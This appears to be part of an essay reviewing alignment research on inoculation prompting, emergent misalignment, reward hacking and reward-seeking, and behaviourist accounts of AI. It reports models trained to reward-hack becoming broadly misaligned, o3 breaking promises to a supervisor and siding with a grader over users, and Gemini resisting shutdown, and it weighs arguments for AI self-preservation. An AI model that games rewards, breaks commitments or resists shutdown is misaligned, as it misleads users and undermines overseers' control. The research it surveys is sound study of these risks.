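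Dubiński and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt repeats the training instruction. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary answers. The 90 answers shared a distinctive format. When the researchers asked for a name in that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training suppressed this in nine runs out of ten. But when the researchers put the same instruction in the test prompt, those nine models gave their name as Hitler almost every time.

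Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Since this is a prohibition, the result is hard to explain if the original instruction worked as permission, and easier to explain if the models were responding to familiar wording. But the effect varied greatly from run to run. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90 per cent of the time.

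These models learned by copying examples, whereas Anthropic's learned by reinforcement. In a test somewhat closer to Anthropic's method, GPT-4.1 was trained on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When the instruction used in training was put back in the prompt, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent when it had been trained on another model's wrong answers. Prompts with similar wording but an innocent or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. So the behaviourist account may fit reinforcement learning less well than it fits copying.

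It also explains when the misconduct returns better than it explains what kind of misconduct returns. The trivia instruction told the model to be truthful and helpful on everything except trivia, yet restoring it brought back misaligned answers to other questions. Nothing in the trivia task connects a wrong answer about geography with harmful advice. The model must have learned that connection earlier, probably from pretraining text in which characters who lie also do other bad things. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas". If so, both accounts are partly right, because the situation determines which persona appears and that persona determines how widely the model misbehaves.

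Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a simpler mechanism. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. They propose that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

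Suppose the model makes a single choice of language and picks Spanish with probability p. Training on a Spanish answer then raises its preference for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, adding the instruction reduces this factor from 0.99 to 0.1. The preference changes less because the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely.

An instruction's effect still depends on its meaning. In experiments with insecure code, a similar instruction that didn't mention the code's flaws did not prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, a model first learned to answer in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations. To predict an instruction's effect, a researcher therefore needs to know both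 what the model learned earlier and what the current training rewards.

Jose and Stastny tried to separate the effect of a belief about hacking from that of an instruction in the prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents in which reward hacking helps developers find faults. The model's answers then favoured hacking, even in a debate, and it rated its own hacks more favourably. If believing that hacking is acceptable were enough to protect a model, this one should have stayed well behaved when it learned to hack.

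The model that had read the documents became more misaligned than models that had not. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only the actual division gives a difference this large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model was somewhat more misaligned even before it learned to hack, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left out the test that accounted for most of this earlier misalignment.

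This counts against the simplest version of the account based on what a model learns about itself. But the belief may have been shallow, changing what the model said about hacking but not the associations that cause misconduct to spread. In a second experiment, the researchers used documents to associate reward hackers with consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. After learning to hack, this model gave many more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking alone had much effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, though they tested only one model and one set of tasks.

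The second experiment is also a problem for a behaviourist who considers only the rewards and the prompt, because what the model had read beforehand changed the effect of the later rewards. Skinner could have counted the reading as part of the model's history, but he would have had to know which parts of that history mattered.

Measuring the model's internal state might help. With one of Chen and colleagues' persona vectors, a researcher can compare the proposed training answers with the model's own answers to the same questions before training begins:

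expected shift = (average activation on training answers − average activation on the model's own answers) · v

Here v is the persona vector. A large positive value for "evil" would suggest that the data may push the model in that direction, even if the text looks harmless. This could be useful because Tan and colleagues found that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some emergent misalignment. But a vector helps only with a trait that someone has thought to measure, and researchers still need to train the model to check the prediction.

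Chen and colleagues have also steered activations during training to limit what a model learns. This has a similar effect to an inoculation prompt without adding any words. If both methods work for the same reason, an instruction matters because of the state it produces in the model, and describing the training only in terms of prompts and rewards would leave out the connection between the methods.

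### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, warned against assuming that a model wants reward because training rewarded it for cheating. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Suppose training has rewarded an agent for eating pizza, and the agent must now choose between the reward and the pizza. A reward optimizer would take the reward, while an agent that had come to value pizza would eat the pizza.

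Turner argues that reward changes the network during training, but that this doesn't make reward the network's goal. Skinner similarly wrote that the Law of Effect, the principle that consequences strengthen or weaken behaviour, "simply specifies a procedure for altering the probability of a chosen response". In his view, it became a theory only when someone added an explanation, such as that food strengthens a response because it is pleasant or reduces tension.

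In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely without having the agent plan ahead using a model of its surroundings. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the dispute arises because "target" can mean either what the training algorithm optimizes or what the resulting network aims at, and these can differ. Experiments are needed to find out what a particular network aims at.

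Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed such an experiment. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores its outputs. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that does what users want. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs so that seeking reward and doing what users want would lead to different behaviour.

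They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred some harmless feature of code, f, and users who preferred the alternative. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The difference in how often the copies used f measures how far the model sides with the grader:

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when users prefer it

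The researchers first described the preference of one party at a time, but the models treated that preference as one the other parties shared. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with directly conflicting preferences avoids this problem. The method was also mostly correct for models that the researchers had trained to favour a particular party, although a model trained to favour users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four tests.

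They then applied the method to saved checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding honesty and the other the finished task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

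| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, believing that the grader rewarded finishing, rather than the opposite, made the odds of the model breaking a promise about twice as high. At the late checkpoint, it made them about 68 times as high. In tests of coding style at four checkpoints, the model also increasingly favored the grader over users, leadership or EU law. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the late model wasn't simply taking the documents more seriously.

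Training a model specifically to hack had a similar effect. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader on one coding feature from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood Research, which had trained both models to hack, had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b more readily learned to seek reward.

This work largely meets the deferral charge, since it shows a disposition growing during a known stage of training. It doesn't identify which tasks or scores caused that growth. OpenAI could find out by repeating that stage without the tasks that a model can pass by cheating. The evidence from o3 comes from a single run, so another run might give a different result.

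The broken promises don't make o3 a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because breaking them also completed the task. The choice of coding style is better evidence, since using single quotation marks to please a grader doesn't help complete the task. In one hand-picked transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that a grader would reward an even one and ignored the user. But Turner's definition requires a model to make such choices reliably.

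The method also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, such as by avoiding further training. Researchers could look for a difference by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether graders can affect its future. If the model wants approval only as a means, the copies that believe graders can't affect its future should lose interest in their approval.

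Jose and Stastny's experience with documents calls for caution here, because a model may repeat a belief without acting on it. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that if a new model showed no gap, they couldn't tell whether the model wasn't seeking reward or the documents had failed. A large gap is easier to interpret, since the documents must have affected what the model did.

### Radical behaviourism applied to AI

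Some writers now apply radical behaviourism to AI. They compare the training algorithm to the Law of Effect, a prompt to the stimuli that set the occasion for a response, and activity in a network's inner layers to private behaviour such as thinking. Each word a model writes becomes part of the situation in which it writes the next, so a long answer is a chain of responses. In their view, a network's training, learning mechanism and capacity fully explain what it does. They consider it futile to study how a particular inner structure produces a behaviour, because a different structure could have produced the same behaviour.

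The comparison suits reinforcement learning better than pretraining. In pretraining, the model's output has no effect on what it reads next, and the algorithm always supplies the right word. A pigeon that pecks the wrong key doesn't get food, but nobody shows it the right peck and adjusts its brain to match.

If different structures can produce the same behaviour now but might lead to different behaviour later, that is a reason to look inside a system. Skinner's colour-preferring pigeon kept earning food until he reversed the task. A developer who could detect such a preference in a model's activations could predict the failure before the task changed. Skinner expected physiology to make this kind of prediction possible.

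Some of these writers also predict that AI systems will inevitably act to preserve themselves, because a system has to survive to receive reinforcement. This is a weak argument for a behaviourist to make, because it doesn't identify a contingency that would teach self-preservation. A language model usually doesn't have to keep itself running during training, since the developer's computers keep it running whatever it writes. The prediction would be more convincing if some training tasks gave higher scores to models that avoided being shut down.

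Ordinary tasks could have this effect by accident. If an interruption leaves a task unfinished and an unfinished task scores nothing, training will reward a model for preventing interruptions. That would fit Gemini's behaviour, since it resisted shutdown during its maths problems but not after them. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with interruptions it can prevent and one with no interruptions, and then comparing how the copies respond to a shutdown.
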